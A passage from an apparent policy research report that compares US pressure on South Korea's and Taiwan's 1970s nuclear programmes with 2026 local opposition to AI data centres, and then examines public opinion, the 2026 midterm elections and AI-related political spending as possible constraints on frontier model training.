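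That month Seoul asked what nuclear help it could expect if it cancelled the French contract, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Canada was withholding its reactor until South Korea promised not to acquire the plant. South Korea made the promise in January 1976, the reactor sale went through the next day, and the French contract was cancelled by the end of the month. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had landed a "knockout blow".

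The programme continued for a time after this setback. According to a 1978 CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, South Korea suspended the weapons work as a whole in December 1976, after more American pressure. The government of Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power after Park's assassination in 1979, did not close the institutes involved until 1982, according to *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020).

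Historians disagree about how far South Korea simply gave in. Choi and Lee argue that Park had been willing to trade away the plant and held out for better terms. They also give France a larger part than most accounts do. The French atomic energy commission wanted the sale, but President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American missile technology and a powerful American computer, and he kept postponing approval. When South Korean officials asked about the delay in December 1975, the company told them that the president doubted their peaceful intentions. Seoul cancelled the following month. Choi and Lee don't dispute that American pressure was essential, but some of it worked by making the seller reluctant, as controls on AI chips are also meant to do.

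### Taiwan's three promises

Taiwan's government faced China, which had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 and claimed the island. It also had good reason to fear losing American protection after Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972. Later that year, American intelligence concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device but probably would not build a stockpile. A research reactor bought from Canada, the same model India used for its nuclear test, could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes what happened next.

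American officials warned Taiwan against reprocessing in 1973, and its foreign minister assured them that it had "definitely dropped" the idea. In the summer of 1976 the Americans found that Taiwan was secretly trying to buy the technology. Ambassador Leonard Unger then took the matter to the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo. The government promised in September to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", and Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work anywhere in its nuclear programme.

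Early in 1977 an American team and an international inspector found suspicious work at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research. According to The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo’s Nuclear Ambitions* (2016), inspectors also caught Taiwan trying to use spent fuel from the research reactor outside the facility. Washington demanded that the institute redirect its research towards producing power, and Chiang agreed in April. In the summer of 1978 American inspectors saw signs of a secret uranium enrichment project, which would have been another way to get bomb material. Chiang promised again but complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

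The CIA had meanwhile recruited people inside the institute, including its deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi. He disappeared with his family on holiday in January 1988 and resurfaced in the United States. Chang said decades later that he had feared ambitious politicians would use the weapons, Focus Taiwan reported. American officials visited the institute soon after he disappeared and found a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Washington made it dismantle the hot cell and shut the research reactor, and insisted that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign another undertaking. In March the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) carried a report that construction of the secret plant had stopped.

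### What made them give in

Foreign governments have to detect a weapons programme before they can press for its end. South Korea's was fairly easy to detect because the country had to buy its plant abroad and the seller disclosed the deal. Taiwan's was harder. After Taiwan promised not to buy a plant, its scientists worked on a small scale at home, and it took inspections and a spy to uncover the work. Twelve years passed between Chiang's first promise and the programme's closure.

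The target also has to believe the threat. Sneider's threat was modest, which probably made it more believable. Members of Congress were already making cancellation of the plant a condition of the reactor loan, so Seoul could not assume that a friendly White House would let the matter drop. A threat to leave South Korea undefended would have been harder to believe, since the United States had its own reasons to stay. It would also have confirmed the fear that had started Project 890. In 1975, two White House staff members, Jan Lodal and David Elliott, warned Kissinger that even if Washington stopped the plant, South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb would remain.

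The threat was effective because both South Korea and Taiwan depended on foreign support. South Korea was building its electricity supply around foreign reactors and still had more than 40,000 American soldiers on its territory. Taiwan relied on Washington for its security and let American inspectors in because it could hardly refuse. Burr says that both the pressure and the promises were easier to manage because Taiwan was a dictatorship, whose leaders could reverse course without worrying about public opinion. Park was in much the same position in South Korea. Voters and party members, who mattered so much in Sweden, played little part in either case.

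Finally, the target government needs an acceptable way to comply. The State Department held a moratorium in reserve as a "face-saving way" for Park to back down, and it offered help with civilian nuclear power and support for a shared regional plant. President Ford assured Seoul that American troops and nuclear weapons would stay. Compliance was also easier because neither government had admitted to a weapons programme, so Park could cancel a training facility and Chiang could promise not to start work that he denied having done. The lack of an admission also let Taiwan's scientists continue, because a promise about reprocessing did not require anyone to disclose past work.

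### The programmes that never began

South Korea and Taiwan are unusual among the countries that Washington pressed to stop their nuclear weapons programmes. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), discussed in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases where a weapons programme was already under way, a rate of about 14 per cent that makes sanctions look largely ineffective.

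Miller (2014), *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the count is misleading because sanctions are most effective before a programme exists. A government that relies on the United States and expects punishment decides not to start. Those that start anyway tend to have little to lose, or want the bomb badly enough to accept the punishment, so sanctions against them usually fail. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the book's reviewers, compares the count to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets issued, which leaves out the drivers who slowed down.

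In Miller's account, a threat deters a state from seeking nuclear weapons only if it is credible and the state depends on the United States through trade, aid or troops. Congress made the threat credible in the second half of the 1970s by passing laws that committed the government to punish any state that took certain steps towards a bomb. Miller tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and found that, after the laws, dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. No country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, though several other countries have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not seem to have been enough without the laws, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970, when the treaty came into force, and 1976.

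This also explains why pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan so late. Both had started before the laws existed and had not expected to be punished. Miller argues that a state can also be surprised by punishment much worse than it expected. Iraq, and Iran for a time, backed down after many countries joined in. Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civilian nuclear industry also makes pressure more effective, because it attracts monitoring that can detect a weapons programme and leaves the state more vulnerable to sanctions. The Kori II loan is an example of that vulnerability.

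A programme that nobody started leaves very little evidence. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, objected that the book documents American threats much better than how foreign governments understood them, and Miller agreed. The main exporters of nuclear technology also agreed to restrict sensitive sales in the same years that Congress was passing its laws, so those restrictions might explain the change instead. Miller answers that export rules applied to everyone, so they cannot explain why America's friends in particular stopped starting programmes.

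That is a good answer, but US protection is another possible explanation. The states that depended most on Washington were often the ones it protected, so they had less need for a bomb. But protection alone can't explain the change, since South Korea and Taiwan both had that protection in the early 1970s. Miller's figures probably do show a real deterrent effect, but its size is much less certain, especially as Washington made exceptions for countries it needed. For example, it sent nuclear fuel to India after Congress had tightened the rules in 1978.

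### When a protector threatens to leave

Besides imposing economic sanctions, a protector can threaten to withdraw military protection. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) examines West Germany, which had an American security guarantee in the 1950s and 1960s but still wanted access to nuclear weapons because it doubted the guarantee would hold. Gerzhoy argues that the United States had to coerce it into restraint. This method combines a threat to abandon the ally if it pursues the bomb with an assurance of continued protection if it doesn't, and it works when the ally cannot defend itself alone.

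The United States threatened Taiwan but gave it little assurance. Washington was moving towards recognising Beijing throughout the years when Chiang was making promises. It switched recognition in January 1979, and its defence treaty with Taiwan lapsed a year later. Macdonald suggests that Taiwan may have believed the American threats but expected to be abandoned whatever it did. If so, continuing in secret was a reasonable gamble, and the lack of assurance may explain why the work went on until 1988 better than weak inspections do.

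Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro set stricter conditions in *Nuclear Politics* (2017). In their theory, a state gets the bomb only if it faces a serious threat from which no ally reliably protects it and can survive the years before the bomb is ready, when an enemy might attack to prevent it. To survive them, it needs either considerable strength of its own or a protector. A threat to withdraw protection therefore works on a weak ally, which would be exposed during those years. A strong ally could take the risk, so its protector has to offer it more security instead. South Korea and Taiwan, each facing a dangerous neighbour, were weak in this sense.

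### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan was buying a reprocessing plant from France at the same time as South Korea. American pressure eventually helped stop that sale too, but Pakistan turned to enriching uranium with centrifuge technology the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought from Europe. Pakistan had a stronger motive than Park. It had lost a war and more than half its population to India in 1971, India had then tested a nuclear device, and Pakistan had no American troops on its border. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, its leader for most of the 1970s, had said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get a bomb, according to Asterisk.

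The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan in 1977 and 1978 but failed to stop its nuclear programme. Offers of help didn't work either, and the reviewer Andrew Coe thinks this was because Pakistan expected to receive the help anyway. Miller suggests that a firmer alliance might have changed Pakistan's mind. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Washington needed Pakistan as a base for the resistance. The Carter and Reagan administrations largely ignored the nuclear programme and sent military aid. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, this American backing removed the punishment and also made an Indian attack on the unfinished programme less likely. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

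North Korea depended on the United States for almost nothing. It traded little with Americans, and the American troops in South Korea were there to fight it, so the United States had no protection to withdraw and could not easily offer any that North Korea would trust. American sanctions from 2002, and later United Nations sanctions, depended on other countries to enforce them. The most important was China, North Korea's ally and main trading partner, which for years enforced them reluctantly. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

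## Local opposition to data centres in the United States

By the end of March 2026, 833 groups in 49 states were campaigning against data centres, up from 396 three months earlier, according to *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026). This opposition begins with people objecting to construction near their homes, as did suburban opposition to the Army's Sentinel missiles, but it is far more widespread. The Army moved those missiles in 1969 and the programme continued elsewhere. Opponents of data centres have stopped dozens of projects, but construction has still sped up, and there is no clear public evidence that a siting dispute has delayed a training run.

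### Bills, water, noise and tax breaks

Many opponents fear higher electricity bills. A large data centre can need new power lines and substations, and utilities recover the cost from their customers. In November 2026 researchers at Cornell University published a study in *Nature Energy* on who pays these costs. They analysed infrastructure projects and demand growth on four large American grids between 2020 and 2025, and data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. They compared the costs each group of customers caused with the bills it received.

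CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that spending on four grids rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025. Data centres caused $8.25 billion of the 2025 total but were billed for only about $3 billion, while households caused just under $3.5 billion and were billed for more than $16 billion. The researchers blame old formulas that divide costs according to past consumption and so assign none to data centres that have not opened yet.

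Households therefore paid about $12.5 billion more than the costs they had caused, but data centres account for only about $5 billion of that. The rest must come from other customers who also paid too little. The researchers also estimated that in 2025 data centres raised wholesale power prices by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth, but had no significant effect in places with fewer data centres, such as New York. Costs rose most in rural and lower-income areas, where the increases were in some cases 76% larger than in cities.

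Other researchers have found a smaller effect on household prices. A team from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania studied 385 data centres and the 42 utilities serving them, and estimated what prices would have been without the new sites. The team attributed about 4% of the rise in household prices and about 15% of the rise in industrial prices to data centres, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. A Columbia University review, partly funded by Google's charitable arm, attributed more of the rise to ageing equipment, fuel prices and protection against severe weather, according to T&D World's *Load Growth Is Only One Piece of the Electricity Price Puzzle*.

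These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Cornell team looked at how grids divided the cost of new infrastructure, which is only part of a household's bill, and rates can rise steeply in one area even when the national average doesn't. The consultancy Brattle modelled a very large new customer joining a grid under dozens of scenarios. That customer could cut everyone else's rates by about 6% or raise them by about 9%, depending largely on spare capacity and the rules about who pays, according to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. Regulators could therefore address much of this grievance by charging data centres more, without blocking any.

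Complaints about water and noise are harder to settle with money. One data centre used 29 million gallons of water in fifteen months before neighbours noticed low water pressure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). A commission in Fort Worth, Texas, has recommended cooling systems that don't evaporate water, stricter noise limits and a study of low-frequency noise.

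Residents also resent tax breaks for rich companies that create few permanent jobs, and confidentiality agreements that stop local officials from discussing a project. Both Democrats and Republicans make such complaints. Rogelberg reports that Democrats tend to raise environmental concerns, while Republicans talk more about secrecy, property values and the changing character of a place.

### What residents can do about it

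Zoning is the most direct way to stop a project. Land zoned for farms or houses must be rezoned before anyone can build a data centre there, and elected officials decide whether to allow it. In Prosper, Texas, a planning commission voted 7–0 in September 2026 to recommend against a $580 million project. The developer withdrew hours before the town council was due to discuss it, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

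Even on land with the right zoning, a data centre usually needs permits, for example for stormwater, backup generators or an on-site power plant. A moratorium temporarily halts approvals, generally by freezing new applications while officials write rules. Seattle's council froze large new data centres in June after receiving more than 98,000 emails, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*. Some councils act before any company has a specific project in the area. Independence County, Arkansas, did so to protect its water supply, adopting a moratorium through 2031, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

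State utility commissions hold hearings on who pays for new power lines and how much a large customer must promise in advance. Opponents can also sue. In July 2026 the developer QTS abandoned a planned 2,100-acre site beside the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after years of protests and legal challenges.

Companies are used to lobbying a governor or a legislature, so they find local politics awkward. They now have to deal with hundreds of local governments, each writing its own rules (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

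### Counting the stopped projects

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, publishes the best-known count of data centre projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) puts the value of projects blocked or delayed in all of 2025 at $156 billion.

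The $130 billion includes both cancelled projects and projects that may only be delayed, and Data Center Watch's public summary does not separate them. Delays were probably much more common than cancellations early in the year. In February, the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database, while more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 had been late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

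Two later counts cover only projects that stopped. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the research firm Relae found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) puts the value of cancelled projects at more than $260 billion, about half of it from the third quarter.

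| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

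Heatmap's third-quarter total is twice Relae's, which shows how much the totals depend on the method. According to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), Heatmap thinks even its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Heatmap also found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled.

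Moratoria have multiplied even faster. Michael Bommarito, who surveys them nationwide, counted 173 new ones in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025.

### New York, Aurora, New Mexico and Memphis

On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year, according to S&P Global (2026). The legislature had already passed a one-year pause on permits, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted by executive order, which she can revoke alone. The order pauses environmental permits for larger facilities. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centres, estimates that the order has delayed a little under one gigawatt of capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

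Residents of Aurora, Colorado, defeated one data centre project and immediately faced another. Vantage Data Centers had planned a 500-megawatt site called Trident, the largest announced in the state, and stood to receive up to $39 million in city tax rebates. The city council rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October. On 23 November the mayor announced that Vantage had abandoned the project, and the same evening the council voted unanimously to stop reviewing new applications across much of the city until September 2027, as OutFront Magazine (2026) reports. Hours before the moratorium took effect, Microsoft applied to build a data centre with about a quarter of Trident's floor area, which residents learned days later. Companies can also still apply to build on undeveloped land on the eastern side of the city, which the council left open to data centres.

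Project Jupiter in New Mexico is much bigger, at $165 billion, and more important to frontier training because Oracle intends it for OpenAI. State regulators blocked a gas pipeline that was to supply it. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, a legal warning that events outside its control may stop it from meeting its obligations, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Local opposition contributed to the delay, along with permits and the difficulty of finding enough power. Oracle has not cancelled the project.

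In Memphis, opposition did not stop construction. Elon Musk's AI company opened its first Colossus data centre there in 2024, in a disused factory, and used it to train its Grok models. It ran gas turbines without air permits while people in the mostly Black neighbourhoods nearby protested about the pollution. The county health department approved 15 turbines in July 2025. The company then built Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware reports that 59 unpermitted turbines supplying it released thousands of tons of pollutants in Mississippi, just across the state line. Residents have most influence while a company still needs permission to start, but Musk's company built before resolving its permit disputes and generated its own power, so it did not have to wait for the grid.

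### Maine and Congress

Maine nearly adopted a statewide moratorium three months before New York. In April 2026 its legislature voted to pause permits for data centres drawing 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill but said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project with strong local support in the town of Jay, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026). She did sign a law excluding data centres from state tax incentives.

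Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an article hostile to the bill. The ban would apply to sites above 20 megawatts with dense server racks or liquid cooling, and to any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would last until Congress passed laws on, among other things, federal approval of AI products, electricity bills and a local veto over each site.

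This is the only one of these measures aimed at training itself. Because it covers upgrades, companies could not expand the campuses where they already train. It would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, to keep companies from moving training abroad. But the House version has only 20 co-sponsors, all Democrats, and President Trump has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". Sanders called for a national moratorium again after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the bill has little chance while Trump can veto it.

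### Why construction keeps growing

*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reported that there were more than 300 local moratoria by the end of October, yet SemiAnalysis expected the industry to add possibly more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027. Nearly half of that capacity was already at an advanced stage of construction. According to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), the 50 gigawatts is a worldwide figure, and SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts for the United States alone, more than double the 2026 total.

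SemiAnalysis also compared the moratoria with individual projects. It found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with a restriction, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to open late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). A moratorium does not usually cancel approvals that a company already has, and a short one may expire before the next approval is due. Some moratoria cover little or none of the land where companies plan to build. Michigan had 45 moratoria but almost no planned capacity that they could affect. In Brownsville, Texas, the moratorium did not apply to SpaceX's site because the city had removed the site from its limits.

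Opponents could stop $260 billion of projects without changing these forecasts much, partly because many of those projects would probably never have opened. The energy consultancy Rystad Energy expects only 121 of the 300 gigawatts that developers have announced for 2027 to 2030 to be built (*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline*, 2026). Analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned American projects credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026). A developer with no customer and no power supply loses little by withdrawing after an angry meeting, but the withdrawal still counts as a victory for the opponents. This does not explain every case, since Vantage and QTS are established companies.

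In 2026, residents were mostly opposing data centres due to open in 2028 or later, and those due in 2027 were already under construction. SemiAnalysis expects 62.2 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2028, but builders have not started on most of it. Nearly 30% of that capacity is in Texas, where the state government has done more than any town to delay construction. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid. On 21 September, the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits, which also delayed data centres with their own power plants.

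The regulator resumed on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott lost the election. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause from January until the legislature passes protections for residents. Rystad estimates the pause would delay about 3 gigawatts of capacity if it lasted until September 2027, and more than 10 if it continued for another year. Most of the delayed capacity would still open by the end of 2030. Ordinary construction delays matter far more, since they are already pushing nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects in 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

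SemiAnalysis expects a total of about 100 gigawatts in the United States in 2027 and 2028 combined, and Rystad expects about 72. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to people with money in the industry and mocks pessimists, so its numbers deserve some caution. But Rystad, whose forecast is much lower, also thinks the pauses delay only a small share.

Rystad expects the lasting change to be in the price of a grid connection. From January 2027, Virginia will require large customers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral, or $750 million for a site the size of Trident. Speculative developers will struggle to raise that much. The companies that train frontier models, or their landlords, are much more likely to have it, so the rules may even make it easier for them to get power.

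### Do siting disputes reach training?

A moratorium on new applications does not affect the data centres where companies train today's models. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) lists a campus in Abilene, Texas, an Amazon site in Indiana and a Microsoft site in Georgia among those used for recent frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-6. All three are already built. A dispute over a new site can affect only later models, and the developer has time to find another site.

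Training is also easier to move than most computing because no user is waiting for a response, whereas a distant data centre can make a chatbot noticeably slower. The journalist Archie Hall, who visited disputed sites in Michigan and Ohio for The Economist, guessed that opposition would change where companies build more than whether they do. However, pretraining works best with a very large number of chips close together, so it needs the huge, power-hungry sites that neighbours fight hardest. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several smaller sites. Going abroad does not always avoid opposition either. Google had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and Denmark has paused new grid connections for data centres.

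If computing power runs short, the company that controls it decides what to cut, and it may cut other uses before training. During a shortage in the summer of 2026, leading AI companies tightened usage limits and began charging heavy users by credits, according to Data Center Richness' *5 Notable Data Center Links, Aug 8 2026* (2026). This suggests that the shortage affected customers early, though it doesn't show whether the companies also cut back on training. They can't keep restricting customers' use indefinitely, because customers' payments help fund the next model.

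The effect of local opposition on AI training also depends on whether buildings or chips are scarcer. If companies can't get enough chips, losing a site hardly matters, because they can put the chips they have somewhere else. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processors may become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. The Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant worries instead that companies will have more chips than places to plug them in. In that case, every blocked site would leave some company with less computing power, and it would be harder to protect training from the shortage.

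Project Jupiter is the project most likely to have delayed a training run, since it is huge, late and meant for a frontier developer. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI planned to train a particular model there. Companies rarely publish their training schedules, so a delay of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed. Restrictions can also slow training less visibly by making computing power more expensive, as Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* suggests they might.

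A long freeze on data centre permits in Texas would test the effect of local opposition much better than anything so far. Eliahou Ontiveros has said that SemiAnalysis would worry about a strict statewide moratorium, such as one in Texas, that also blocked data centres with their own power. The Texas permit freeze in autumn 2026 was of that kind, but it lasted only eight weeks.

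## Public opinion, the 2026 elections and the courts

In the autumn of 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and three in four midterm voters opposed a new data centre in their community. The elections on 3 November gave Democrats both houses of Congress. Yet by early December no law or court order had limited the training of a frontier model. For public opinion to affect a training run, voters have to care enough to change their vote, the winners have to pass a law, the law has to put a duty on developers, and that duty has to change what they train or when.

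### What people want

An Associated Press-NORC Center poll of American adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, found that 64% thought AI development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

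In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted between 16 and 18 September, very few favoured stopping AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most wanted it to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI that managed the risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Voters disagreed about who should be in charge, with 28% naming the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

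Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) goes further, claiming that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". The CBS poll contradicts this part of its claim, and Public Citizen is a consumer advocacy group that is now suing the AI companies. Support for regulation looks firmer. A University of Maryland (2025) survey found Americans receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favoured all five regulatory proposals in the survey. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there is little polling on limits to AI development outside the United States and Britain.

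Views on the speed of AI in general are a poor guide to how many people would accept a cap on training runs, especially after a campaign about what it would cost. Views on data centres are an even poorer guide. In an August 2026 academic survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centre construction in their own communities, including 52% of Republicans. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that when asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A company that solved its water, noise and billing problems could therefore win over many opponents without changing its models.

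### How far it decides votes

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. In other reports of the same poll, voters were rating AI and data centres together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that over half of voters called data centres a major factor.

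People can call any number of issues major, so that figure doesn't show how voters rank them. In the same CBS exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major issue, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Before the election, respondents to a Marquette poll in Wisconsin strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

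Republican voters are the best test of whether opposition to data centres changes votes, because their party's president was the industry's most prominent supporter. Most of them opposed a data centre in their area, but most still voted Republican.

The August survey suggests that the issue did move some votes. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and the link held after the researchers allowed for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But the influence could run the other way, since people who had soured on President Trump may also have soured on the data centres he was promoting. Other discontent could also explain the result. Trump's approval stood at 38% in the early exit polls, and most voters disliked his tariffs and the war with Iran. CBS News (2026) describes the election as clearly a referendum on him.

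### Ballots and races

Voters in ten states decided directly on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against the industry in 40, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. All the measures concerned buildings, and while some were outright bans, others only advised officials to act. Trackers report different totals.

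Ohio also had the Senate race in which data centres probably mattered most. The Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, who had voted for tax breaks for developers. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor" around Husted's neck. In Texas, Governor Abbott had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development" before he froze permits. His challenger, Gina Hinojosa, called the freeze a pause "in name only". Democrats who campaigned partly on a moratorium won the governorships of Texas and Georgia.

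Two of the winners, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, know more about frontier models than most. Wiener sponsored California's frontier safety law, and Rutinel wrote a broad AI law in Colorado. Both will enter the House in January 2027.

### The money on each side

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political committee, so the largest source of money on the side of stricter regulation was itself a frontier developer.

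Supporters of regulation outspent their direct opponents. Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Technology donors gave far more to general Republican causes. Elon Musk alone spent over $445 million on the election.

The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, who lost.

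Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But many of the 41 were in safe seats, and most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, the network and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost to a Democrat (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

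By late October, the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to figures from The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The Intercept thinks the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular it was. Leading the Future's explanation is that money goes further in primaries, where few voters know the candidates.

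### Do politicians and companies fear the voters?

One reading of this evidence is that many people tell pollsters AI should slow down, but few care enough to vote on it. They vote on prices and their view of Trump instead. On this reading, the industry has enough money and allies in Washington to wait them out. The loss in Manhattan fits only partly, because the industry's side was outspent there.

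Politicians can act on an issue before there is proof that it decides elections. Abbott changed course months before the vote. Byron Donalds, the incoming Republican governor of Florida, accepted more than $2 million in advertising support from Leading the Future and then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after an outcry among OpenAI's employees over the Bores race, although that pressure came more from staff than from the public. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending.

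Politicians seem to fear the voters, but so far mostly over data centres, children's safety and jobs. Some evidence could settle whether that fear extends to training. The most useful would be a recorded vote in Congress on limiting frontier models. Senate roll calls on missile defence show how opposition grew there, but no comparable record exists for AI training. A few Republicans voting against Trump's wishes would be stronger evidence than any poll. Survey researchers could also ask people to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates who differ on AI, taxes and immigration, and measure how often the AI position changes the choice. For companies, the evidence would be internal records showing why a training schedule changed.

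### From an election to a duty on developers

A federal law limiting training would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Before the midterms, lawmakers from both parties had introduced AI bills that failed to pass. But the new Democratic majorities can investigate without the president's consent, and Senator Ed Markey suggested that technology executives would face many subpoenas.

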